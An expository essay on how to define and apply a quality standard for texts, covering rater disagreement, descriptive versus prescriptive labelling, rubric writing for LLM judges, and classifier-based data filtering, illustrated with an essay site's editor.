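Raters sometimes disagree because nobody has told them whose judgement to give. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *descriptive* labelling, in which raters give their own opinions, as in a survey, from *prescriptive* labelling, in which they apply a standard set out in somebody else's guidelines, whether or not they agree with it.

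To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but saw only a short definition.

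| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters who had the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their own opinions. Disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same posts, so the raters with the definition were probably falling back on their own views. An editor who tells hired raters to "keep the well-written ones" can expect much the same result.

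Prescriptive labelling suits an organisation that already knows what it wants, such as a social media company enforcing a content policy. If the essay site hires twenty people to label stories on the editor's behalf, they should apply the editor's standard, and each disagreement means that somebody has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Descriptive labelling is suitable when the site wants to learn what its readers like. Disagreement is then part of what it wants to learn, so a low kappa is no reason to retrain anybody. Röttger and colleagues warn against labelling without choosing between the two, because the resulting labels neither record a range of opinions nor apply one consistently.

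Raters who follow the same guidelines can agree with each other and still misjudge quality. If they were told to reject any story with three clichés on its first page, they would have a very high kappa but might reject a comic monologue that the editor loves. If Sibley was right that no list of features captures good writing, guidelines for taste are more likely to have this problem than guidelines for hate speech. The site can check by having the editor label a few hundred of the same stories without looking at the guidelines, then comparing the editor's verdicts with the raters'.

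### What a majority vote hides

When several people label each item, engineers usually keep only the most common verdict. Suppose 40% of the site's readers love stories without a plot and the rest can't stand them. If five randomly chosen readers vote on each story, they will reject about two-thirds of the plotless ones. A classifier trained on the results will learn that such stories are usually bad, and its training labels won't show that two readers in five disagree.

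The usual accuracy test also hides the problem, because it compares the classifier with the same majority labels. Gordon and colleagues tested a toxicity model by ROC AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one. The model scored 0.97 against majority labels, but only 0.73 against the estimated settled opinions of individual raters. A perfect predictor of the majority label would also have scored about 0.73, so predicting that label better could hardly have raised the score. The same method made almost no difference on a task where people agree, choosing the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. A perfect predictor of the majority label was still 99.7% accurate on that task.

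A year later, in *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed making the choice of raters explicit. Their system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. Whoever runs the filter specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and reports the median result. The jury can change with the comment, so that more women judge comments about women. On the essay site, the jury for poems could be made up of people who read poetry.

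The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of more than 17,000. A standard model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points, but the error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury system cut the errors for these two groups to 0.62 and 0.65. Sixteen moderators of online communities then chose juries in which the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and their choices changed 14% of the verdicts. The researchers had no independent standard of toxicity, so they couldn't show that the new verdicts were better. But anyone who uses the original labels unchanged is also making a choice, and it affects about one comment in seven.

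Gordon and colleagues have evidence against the common assumption that demographic groups account for most differences of taste. When their system was given only each rater's groups, its average error was 0.81, not much better than the standard model's 0.90. Identifying the individual rater as well reduced the error to 0.61. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how particular people react to particular items. Xu and Jurgens add that a model that treats a group as having one opinion may reproduce a stereotype of it. A site that recruits two older women and two younger men can't assume it has covered the tastes of either group.

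Differences between individuals can be quite stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses a case in which disagreement came largely from lasting differences between raters, including how strict they were, rather than from random error or difficult items alone. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Even on this seemingly logical question, the kappas between pairs were only 0.31 to 0.41, and each person had habits, such as choosing "neutral" unusually often. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" for cases like these, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

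Researchers now have many ways to keep that variation. Xu and Jurgens survey more than 110 works and describe a shift from estimating one true label per item to predicting the verdicts of individuals, groups or a whole population. The most successful models give each rater their own settings but assume that raters resemble one another to some extent. If a rater has labelled only twenty stories, the model can also use labels from raters with similar habits to predict that rater's verdicts.

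Belay and colleagues use a simpler method, grouping raters by how they label. They calculate kappa (κ) for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled, treat 1 − κ as the distance between them, and sort nearby raters into clusters. Each cluster votes separately, and they train a single model to predict each cluster's verdict. Eleven raters of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for instance, fell into clusters of three, three and five. The method needs no personal information, and across 40 datasets in 18 languages it generally beat both majority voting and modelling each rater separately.

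Belay and colleagues scored the models by how well they predicted the overall majority label, so the gains are stronger evidence that clusters help to predict the majority than that they help to represent minority tastes. They also set the number of clusters by the smallest number of raters who had labelled any item, so three clusters don't mean that the raters had three tastes.

### Choosing between an editor, a panel, readers and several filters

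Copying one named editor makes sense when readers come to the site for that editor's taste. Everybody knows whose standard it is, and having the editor judge some stories more than once gives a direct measure of how well a filter could do. If the editor slips on 12% of stories, even a filter that always predicted the editor's settled verdict would match only 88% of fresh labels, so engineers who reach that figure should stop trying to raise it. They can get cleaner labels by asking the editor to judge the same story three times, months apart, and taking the most common verdict. If the slips are independent, this reduces the error from 12% to about 4%. The extra judgements are worthwhile for stories near the cut-off, but not for obvious rejections.

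An expert panel reduces slips in the same way without making anyone reread a story, as long as its members share a standard. If they don't, the vote may produce a compromise that none of them would defend. *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) models each judge's scores as a mixture of a view shared with others, a personal view and chance. A site choosing its panel should drop a candidate whose verdicts change at random. But a candidate who consistently disagrees with the others may just have a different taste, or may be one of Hume's true judges, who detects the leather in the wine when others can't. Selecting panel members by their agreement with the group would exclude both kinds of people and make the panel look more reliable than the pool of candidates it came from.

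A sample of readers is the natural choice if the site aims to please its readers. But the site has to decide which readers it wants to please, and people who volunteer to rate stories probably read more than most. It also needs many raters. If half of all readers would like a story, the share among five random raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and among a hundred by about 5. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and mention one study that used 641 people for 15 items. Training a classifier takes fewer raters per story because it can learn from ratings of similar stories. The site could instead ask an LLM to play the part of different readers, but Xu and Jurgens report that such simulations depend heavily on the prompt and the model, and that LLMs' judgements show less disagreement than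 people's.

Training several filters is worth the extra work when readers have stable but conflicting tastes. The site could train one filter on readers who like plotless stories and another on those who don't, publish anything that either accepts, and recommend each story to the readers most likely to enjoy it. This would publish some stories that a majority vote would have rejected, but it would also give bad stories more chances to get through. If three filters each accept 5% of the stories that nobody would like, and their errors are independent, about 14% of those stories will get past at least one.

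The site should also check that the groups are real before it builds a filter for each. It can split the labelled stories into two random halves, cluster the raters separately on each half, and see whether the same people end up together. If they don't, the clusters are probably noise, and the site would do better to spend its money on more labels.

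## Writing the standard as a rubric

If the essay site decides to copy its editor with an LLM judge, somebody has to write the judge's instructions. It works better for the editor to grade a sample of stories before drafting the rubric, because people partly find out what they want by looking at examples. The editor writes down a reason for each rejection, groups the reasons into criteria, and separates the conditions every story must meet from matters of degree. The editor then adds examples on both sides of each boundary and grades again.

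### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check an LLM's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those marks.

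Nine practitioners who had built LLM products tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They worked with GPT-3.5's outputs for 100 tweets. For each tweet, it had picked out up to three well-known people or things and written a sentence about each. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output in which GPT-3.5 had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade, but grading changes their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

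Only two of the nine participants chose to grade before seeing any criteria, and both found it very useful. One said grading had revealed rules missing from the instructions given to GPT-3.5. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at "at least 20 examples first".

Grading also showed that people can mean different things by the same words. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want "Nike" picked out at all if it came from "#Nike", while another wanted to keep "Nike" and remove only the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character. It matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading couldn't have fixed the mismatch, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

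Criteria drift may not always improve a standard. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun condition may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to GPT-3.5's mistakes. An editor who has just read fifty dull stories could easily overrate the fifty-first. Regrading the first ten stories at the end, in a new order and without looking at the old grades, would show whether the editor has become more lenient, but not whether the leniency is a mistake.

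Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, and compare them to the law, which courts keep interpreting as new cases arrive. Their study can't confirm this, because the sessions were short and more than half of the participants were interested in revising their checks further given more time. Teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work, so the effect probably isn't limited to software developers.

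### From reasons to criteria

The editor can start with twenty stories but will need more to finish the rubric. If a fault affects 5% of submissions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen stories is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for twenty stories and 95% for sixty. The editor should also add some stories that were hard to decide on, since a random sample may contain mostly obvious rejections.

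A reason is most useful if it points to a particular passage. "Boring" could mean almost anything, but "we already know she's sad", written beside the fourth paragraph, shows the rubric's writer what to look for. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a way to turn such comments into criteria automatically. An LLM uses a draft rubric to comment on a text, and a second step compares its comments with the expert's. Another LLM then revises the rubric. It looks for criteria that are too broad, repetitive or unclear about when they apply, and for concerns missing from the rubric. It leaves alone the criteria that already match the expert's comments. An editor can sort handwritten reasons in the same way.

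A person should still decide which criteria to keep. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help, on 100 product descriptions written by an LLM. Two of the researchers had judged 49 of the descriptions to be bad. SPADE produced nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers chose, caught 73%. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen had an LLM check that the whole description was positive.

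Both sets of checks also rejected 39% of the good descriptions, about 20 of 51, which would be far too many for the essay site. On a second task, extracting information from 84 doctor-patient calls, having a person choose the criteria reduced the number of checks from five to three, but the checks didn't catch any more of the bad outputs. The two systems also selected their checks differently, so the choice of criteria may not explain all of the improvement on product descriptions.

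The next decision is which criteria a story has to meet. One of the nine practitioners pointed out that a output can fail some criteria and still be acceptable, while others "must absolutely pass". On the essay site, a story must be the writer's own work, however charming it is. Liveliness is a matter of degree, so a slightly flat story with a superb ending might deserve a place. The editor should keep the list of must-have conditions short, because wrongful rejections add up. If ten conditions each wrongly fail 3% of good stories, and the errors are independent, the site will reject about 26% of good stories.

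Matters of degree need weights. In the scheme that Rao and Callison-Burch use, each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and faults have negative weights:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

The formula raises any negative result to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. Suppose clarity and liveliness each have a weight of 3, a good ending has 2, and padding has −2. A story with full marks for clarity and half marks for both liveliness and its ending would score (3 + 1.5 + 1) / 8 = 0.69. If it were also padded, it would score 3.5 / 8 = 0.44. With a cut-off of 0.6, the site would publish the first version and reject the second.

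Small differences in a graded criterion may mean little. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 chatbot conversations, it was right 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. The scales may not explain the whole gap, because the criteria also differed in subject. Even so, an editor who can't describe the difference between levels 6 and 7 should probably merge them.

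After adding examples near each boundary, the editor should grade a fresh batch of stories and regrade the old ones, because the old grades reflect the old criteria. One EvalGen participant twice failed an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades, which would have steered the tool toward a criterion the participant no longer believed in. The editor can stop for now when a new batch no longer changes the rubric.

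Later edits need the same check, even if they look harmless. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking revisions could pass the usual tests and still reduce a judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the texts it was meant for. The wording of a criterion may also influence the verdict more than it should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple model could predict LLM judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric's text alone. This could be partly because some criteria are harder to meet. Even so, if nearly all stories pass a criterion, or nearly all fail it, the editor should read a few of them to find out why.

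### How specific a criterion should be

Lawyers have long argued about how specific laws should be. They distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from *standards*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. This legal sense of "standard" is narrower than an editor's whole idea of good writing. In Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a legal standard required afterwards. In a rubric, "at least 50 words" is a precise criterion, like a rule, and "the story feels alive" is an open one, like a legal standard.

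According to Kaplow, rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. Suppose a precise criterion takes the editor ten extra hours to write but saves a human rater twenty seconds a story. The time saved equals the editor's extra time after 1,800 stories, and the essay site has a million.

An LLM judge changes this calculation because it can apply an open criterion almost as quickly as a precise one. The drawback of an open criterion is then inconsistency. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLMs assess research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The LLMs disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts where a criterion called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% where it concerned listing things or depth. An open criterion also leaves the LLM to decide what the words mean. A court has the authority to interpret a legal standard, and later courts can follow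 its decision. An LLM judge has no such authority to decide what "alive" should mean on this site, and it normally interprets the word afresh for each story.

The problem with precise criteria is that they cover the wrong cases. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a check for excessive praise in an educational AI system's responses. It originally went off whenever three or more phrases of praise appeared close together, even if a reader would not have found them excessive. The team replaced the count with a description of the kind of response it wanted to catch, and required that the case be unambiguous.

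A badly aimed rule doesn't always need to become an open criterion. Kaplow treats when a law gets its content and how complicated it is as separate questions. The 50-word minimum that rejected a fine 45-word poem can remain a rule if the site exempts poems. The exemption makes the rule slightly harder to write and apply, but nobody has to judge whether a text is "long enough".

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily work out what it requires. A writer can easily meet a published word limit before submitting. But writers can also meet a precise criterion without improving the story. If the site published a limit of three adverbs a page, they would delete adverbs and leave dull scenes unchanged.

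The site should therefore use precise criteria for conditions of entry and for faults that look nearly the same every time, such as duplicate submissions. Most faults of writing vary too much for that, so the editor can begin with a short, open criterion and add a decision about each hard case, as courts build up precedents. This spreads the work of making the criterion precise over time and limits it to cases that arise.

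### A worked example: "no padding"

Suppose the editor's reasons for rejecting stories include "we already know she's sad", "start on page two" and "says it three times". The editor groups them under padding and writes a first version of the criterion: "No padding. Every sentence must add something new." Then this passage arrives, in a story about a man whose wife is in surgery:

> He checked his phone. Nothing. He washed a cup. He checked his phone. Nothing. He dried the cup and washed it again. He checked his phone. It was ringing, and he laid it face down on the counter.

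A judge that applies the first version literally should fail this passage, because several of its sentences repeat earlier ones. The editor would keep the passage because the repetition makes the reader wait along with the man, and the last sentence would have little force without it.

The first version also produces false passes. Suppose a story about a funeral opens by describing a train with six carriages and a café that sells four kinds of sandwich, and none of this matters later. The opening meets the criterion because every sentence adds something new, but it is the kind of opening the editor was objecting to with "start on page two".

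A second version could read like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Padding is a passage that readers could skip without losing an event, an insight into a character, a joke, a mood or a fact that the story uses later. |
| Test | Quote the passage. Read the story without it and name what the reader loses. If you can't name anything, the passage is padding. |
| Just counts as padding | "She was furious. She could feel how angry she was." The second sentence only repeats the first. |
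| Just doesn't count | "She was furious. She folded the napkin until it wouldn't fold any more." The second sentence shows her holding the anger in. |
| Exception | Repetition isn't padding if a later line depends on it. Quote that line. |

The phone passage now passes under the exception, with its last sentence as the evidence, and the train fails the test. The editor still has to decide how much padding a story can contain. The penalty could apply when padding makes up more than a tenth of the words. A program can count the words in the quoted passages, which is safer than asking the LLM to estimate the share. A tenth is only a first guess. If several stories the editor loves are 15% padding by this definition, either the limit or the definition is wrong.

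The new version takes longer to write and check, and it still leaves some room for interpretation. A lenient judge could say that almost any passage creates a mood, including the list of sandwiches, and Sibley's objection to rules applies to "mood" as much as to "graceful". So the editor should read a sample of the passages the judge excused as well as those it marked.

This criterion may need more checking than most. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the judge recognised 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. The test used one model and made-up conversations, and a wordy chatbot reply isn't the same as a padded story. Still, a judge that misses wordiness in a short answer could easily miss it in 4,000 words of fiction.

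### Locking the rubric and asking for evidence

Even a careful rubric can change its meaning, because an LLM judge interprets the words afresh for each text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rulers, a system meant to prevent this. An LLM first turns the rubric into a checklist. The system then locks the checklist and records a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered a word. For every text, the judge gives each item 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. It also has to quote the text word for word and explain why each broader score isn't one level higher or lower. A program checks that the quotations appear in the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the scale that human raters use.

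Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. On student essays, GPT-4o reached 0.44 when it just read the rubric and gave a score, and 0.71 with Rulers. Across four collections of texts and four LLMs, Rulers did better than four rival methods in 14 of 16 comparisons and did worse in the other two, both on summaries.

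The rival methods didn't have the 200 scored examples in that comparison, so the researchers also gave them the same final adjustment. On essays, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, this raised the simple method from 0.46 to 0.54, still well below the 0.71 for Rulers. On summaries, it brought a rival checklist method up to 0.39, almost level with Rulers at 0.40.

The separate contributions of the lock and the quotations are less clear. Removing either one reduced agreement on all four collections, but on essays the score fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, which is less than the standard error of the reduced system's score. The particular checklist seems to matter little, since five checklists that an LLM made separately from the same essay rubric gave scores between 0.70 and 0.71.

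Locking a rubric also locks in its mistakes. If the essay site had locked "every sentence must add something new", the judge would have had even less room to accept the phone passage. The quotation check proves only that the words are in the story, not that they support the verdict. Some faults, such as a lack of liveliness, can't be shown by quoting a sentence the way padding can. For criteria that no short quotation can settle, Rulers lowers its confidence or refers the text to a person. Hong and colleagues also warn that writers may learn to write for a fixed checklist, and that a new kind of text may need new human-scored examples.

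*Beyond Drift*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, deals with the related problem of a judge that contradicts itself on subjective qualities such as humour. It blames criteria that shift unnoticed while the model reasons freely. Its method generates a large pool of questions about the text and keeps those with the greatest *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average. In the usual notation, with *S* for the verdict and *A* for the answer:

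gain = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of the stories are good, the uncertainty about a story is 1 bit. A question that every story passes doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A question that 90% of good stories and 30% of bad ones pass reduces it by about 0.3 bits. A second question that rejects the same bad stories adds little, so the method also discourages redundant criteria.

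The paper reports that its method was more consistent and agreed more closely with people on six benchmarks than free reasoning or a fixed questionnaire. But a question can be informative for the wrong reason. Length predicts human essay scores quite well, so "Is it longer than 800 words?" might have a high information gain, but the editor should still remove it.

### Rubrics that models write for themselves

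Besides turning a rubric into a checklist, an LLM can draft the rubric itself, though its criteria may not all match those people would write. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five LLMs for criteria for judging conversations, news summaries, biomedical summaries and responses to instructions. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria for each, most of which matched criteria people had written. The match was weaker for summaries. In one test on news summaries, only 20% of the distinct criteria from GPT-4o-mini had a human counterpart.

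The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently. Their scores usually agreed 70% to 90% of the time, whether or not the instructions included examples. The models agreed less with each other and with people. When they used human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations, but only about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical ones. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on specialist material.

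Having a model clarify an existing rubric has a similar weakness. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which an LLM split rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and rewrote selected clauses without seeing human labels. LLM judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. An editor can still save time by asking a model for a draft. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by how many of the suggested criteria they had wanted. But the editor should grade the first sample before reading the draft, so that the model's suggestions don't replace reasons the editor would have found alone.

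## Teaching the standard through examples

An editor who can't say what makes a story lively can probably still pick two thousand favourites. Those favourites can serve as the reference set for a quality classifier, which needs no written criteria. Developers of language models have the most experience with this method, because they use it to choose training text from the web. Their filters improve the models, but they also reject a lot of text for its subject or style.

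### From a reference set to a score

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, describes the usual steps. A program first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (384 in this study) that is similar for similar texts. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish texts in the reference set from an equal number in the ordinary collection. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier then scores the ordinary collection, and the developers keep the top-scoring fraction, perhaps 10%.

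The ordinary collection includes good texts as well as bad ones. On the essay site, it would include some stories the editor would love but hasn't read yet.

### What the score means

Let *p*ᵣ(*x*) be the probability of drawing a text *x* at random from the reference set, and *p*ₒ(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the ordinary set. If the classifier trains on equal numbers from each, an ideal one gives *x* the score

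*s*(*x*) = *p*ᵣ(*x*) / (*p*ᵣ(*x*) + *p*ₒ(*x*))

This is the probability that a copy of *x* in the training data came from the reference set. If we write *r* for the ratio *p*ᵣ(*x*) / *p*ₒ(*x*), the score is *r* / (*r* + 1), which rises whenever *r* rises. An ideal classifier therefore ranks texts by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the ordinary set, not by how typical they are of the reference set.

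Suppose stories about a grandparent's funeral make up 2% of the editor's favourites but 4% of all submissions. Ghost stories told in letters make up 0.4% of the favourites but just 0.1% of submissions.

| Kind of story | Share of favourites | Share of submissions | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Ghost story in letters | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.8 |

The funeral story is five times as typical of the favourites, but its score is much lower.

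This ranking makes sense if the favourites are a fair sample of the good submissions. If one submission in ten is good, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that a story is good is 0.1 × *r*, which is 5% for a funeral story and 40% for a ghost story in letters. The calculation allows for the unread good stories in the ordinary set, so they don't spoil the ranking.

This method stops working if the favourites come from outside the submissions. If the editor fills the reference set with prize-winning magazine fiction, a high score means that a submission resembles magazine fiction, and many good submissions don't. Developers of language models are usually in this position, since they take their examples from places like Wikipedia and then filter the whole web.

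### Why the filtered text may not resemble the examples

Many developers assume that the filter finds more text like the reference set, and that they would train on the reference set itself if it were big enough. Nait Saada and colleagues tested these assumptions on RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They drew reference sets from six sources, including instructions and answers for chatbots, web pages about mathematics, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then ran each filter at several levels of strictness and trained small language models on the text it kept.

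As the filter became stricter, the models usually got better at predicting the next word in the reference set at first, and then got worse. If the assumption were right, they would have kept improving. With two of the reference sets, models trained using the strictest filters predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web. But the same models generally got better at answering the science questions as the filter became stricter. The main exception was the filter based on mathematics pages, which could be too strict. When the science questions were the reference set, both results improved together.

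The ratio explains how this can happen. With a cut-off of 0.5, the essay site would reject every funeral story, even though they make up 2% of the editor's favourites. The filter leaves out whatever the favourites have in common with ordinary submissions. To check this, the researchers divided one reference set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also more like the science questions, so the models could improve on the questions while getting worse on the reference set as a whole.

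Nait Saada and colleagues also compared the filter with a method that picks web text to match the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was a collection of chatbot answers, models trained on the matched text predicted those answers better than models trained on the filtered text, but they answered fewer science questions correctly.

In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to select the top 20% of the web collection as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. A second model, trained on the top 1% of web text as ranked by a filter based on the new set, answered 53.8% correctly. Filtering again was therefore better than training on the reference set. But that set was itself filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than pages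 chosen by hand.

The researchers conclude that these filters are useful mainly for removing bad text, not for finding a small "golden" subset. Part of their evidence comes from models trained on web text from separate score bands. Models trained on middling bands predicted the top 5% of texts better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middling text was more varied. The accuracy results fit the conclusion less well, because answers to the science questions usually kept improving under strict filters. Training on high-scoring text can evidently improve results on a particular test even when the scores are not a good guide to quality in general.

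The essay site would probably do best to let a classifier reject the worst submissions and have an LLM judge or the editor choose among the rest.

### The standard hidden in the examples

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 had much the same effect as a rule that poems are worse than news reports, though nobody there wrote such a rule. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter, using Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as the reference set. Their copy gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with an average score one percentage point higher.

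Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among students' opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. An essay site with this filter would probably reject many personal essays before anyone considered how well they were written.

The scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' was only 0.12, and the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored especially high. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

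Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, show more directly that the choice of reference set affects which pages a filter removes. They collected pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page, then scored the pages with several classifiers that differed only in their reference set. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove about 10% from each occupation if it ignored people's occupations.

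The filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when its reference set was like GPT-3's, and 25% of quilters' pages when the reference set was pages that Wikipedia cites. When the researchers also tried keeping only the top 10% of pages, a filter based on links from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, and one based on Wikipedia kept 33% of sopranos' pages. Differences in quality can't explain why changing the reference set changes which occupations the filter favours. But the study didn't have people judge the pages, so some of the home inspectors' pages may have been poor.

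Both studies examined filters that developers have since partly replaced. In 2024, the benchmark DataComp-LM introduced an influential reference set that doesn't rely on Wikipedia or books. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as a mixture of machine-written instructions and answers with popular answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on such examples gave low scores to news articles, perhaps because they aren't written as questions and answers. By contrast, news was among the subjects that did best under the Reddit and GPT-3 reference sets.

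A classifier can also pick up differences that nobody cares about. One of the reference sets that Nait Saada and colleagues used had shorter texts than the web collection, so their classifier gave higher scores to short texts. Changing the lengths in the reference set didn't fix this until they also chose shorter texts for the ordinary set.

Newer datasets are designed to limit such effects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes sorting web pages into 24 topics before comparing their quality, so that a travel page is compared with other travel pages instead of with science lessons. The model's developers discard the bottom 40% within each topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times.

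Another approach is to choose ordinary examples that are harder to tell apart from the good ones. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) took their ordinary examples from texts that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These texts were typically fluent but not very useful, so the new classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising fluent writing. The researchers report that this improved results for French and Spanish.

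They still couldn't tell whether their classifiers had learned to recognise quality or formatting. A model trained on French text chosen by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages had a higher average score than one trained on the choices of a French classifier. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) similarly improved French, German and Chinese models with a filter whose examples were all in English (*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*). Such classifiers must have learned something besides vocabulary, which could be clear reasoning or the layout of an encyclopedia article or a chatbot's answer.

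This uncertainty matters less to developers of language models than to the essay site. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses "quality" to mean predicted usefulness for training, which it distinguishes from a document's intrinsic quality. If a preference for questions and answers produces a better chatbot, its developers may be happy to keep it, but a writer whose story the site rejects for not resembling an encyclopedia article has a reasonable complaint.

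The site can reduce the problem by matching its examples. For each favourite, it could look for a story the editor rejected that has the same genre, a similar subject and about the same length. The classifier then can't separate the two groups by those features. But matching only works for features that somebody thinks of, and the favourites may also share others, such as a setting or frequent use of the present tense.

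### Having an LLM grade the examples

Developers can also combine examples with written criteria. An LLM grades a sample of texts against criteria in a short prompt, and a small classifier learns from these examples to predict the grades. This avoids the cost of running the LLM on billions of pages.

The best-known case is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how its developers had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt tells the model to add up points:

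| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on educational topics, even if the page also has advertisements |
| Second | Some relevant material, but perhaps superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content |
| Third | Coherent material that suits educational use and introduces ideas from school curricula |
| Fourth | Clear, focused material like a textbook chapter, at no higher than grade-school level |
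| Fifth | Outstanding, easy-to-follow teaching material with detailed reasoning and nothing irrelevant |

The model also had to justify each grade in up to 100 words. The developers chose a school-level standard so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

They then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the grades, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept text that scored at least 3. Filtering 15 trillion tokens of web text this way took 6,000 H100 processor-hours and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, the filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the set of science questions that includes ARC-Easy.

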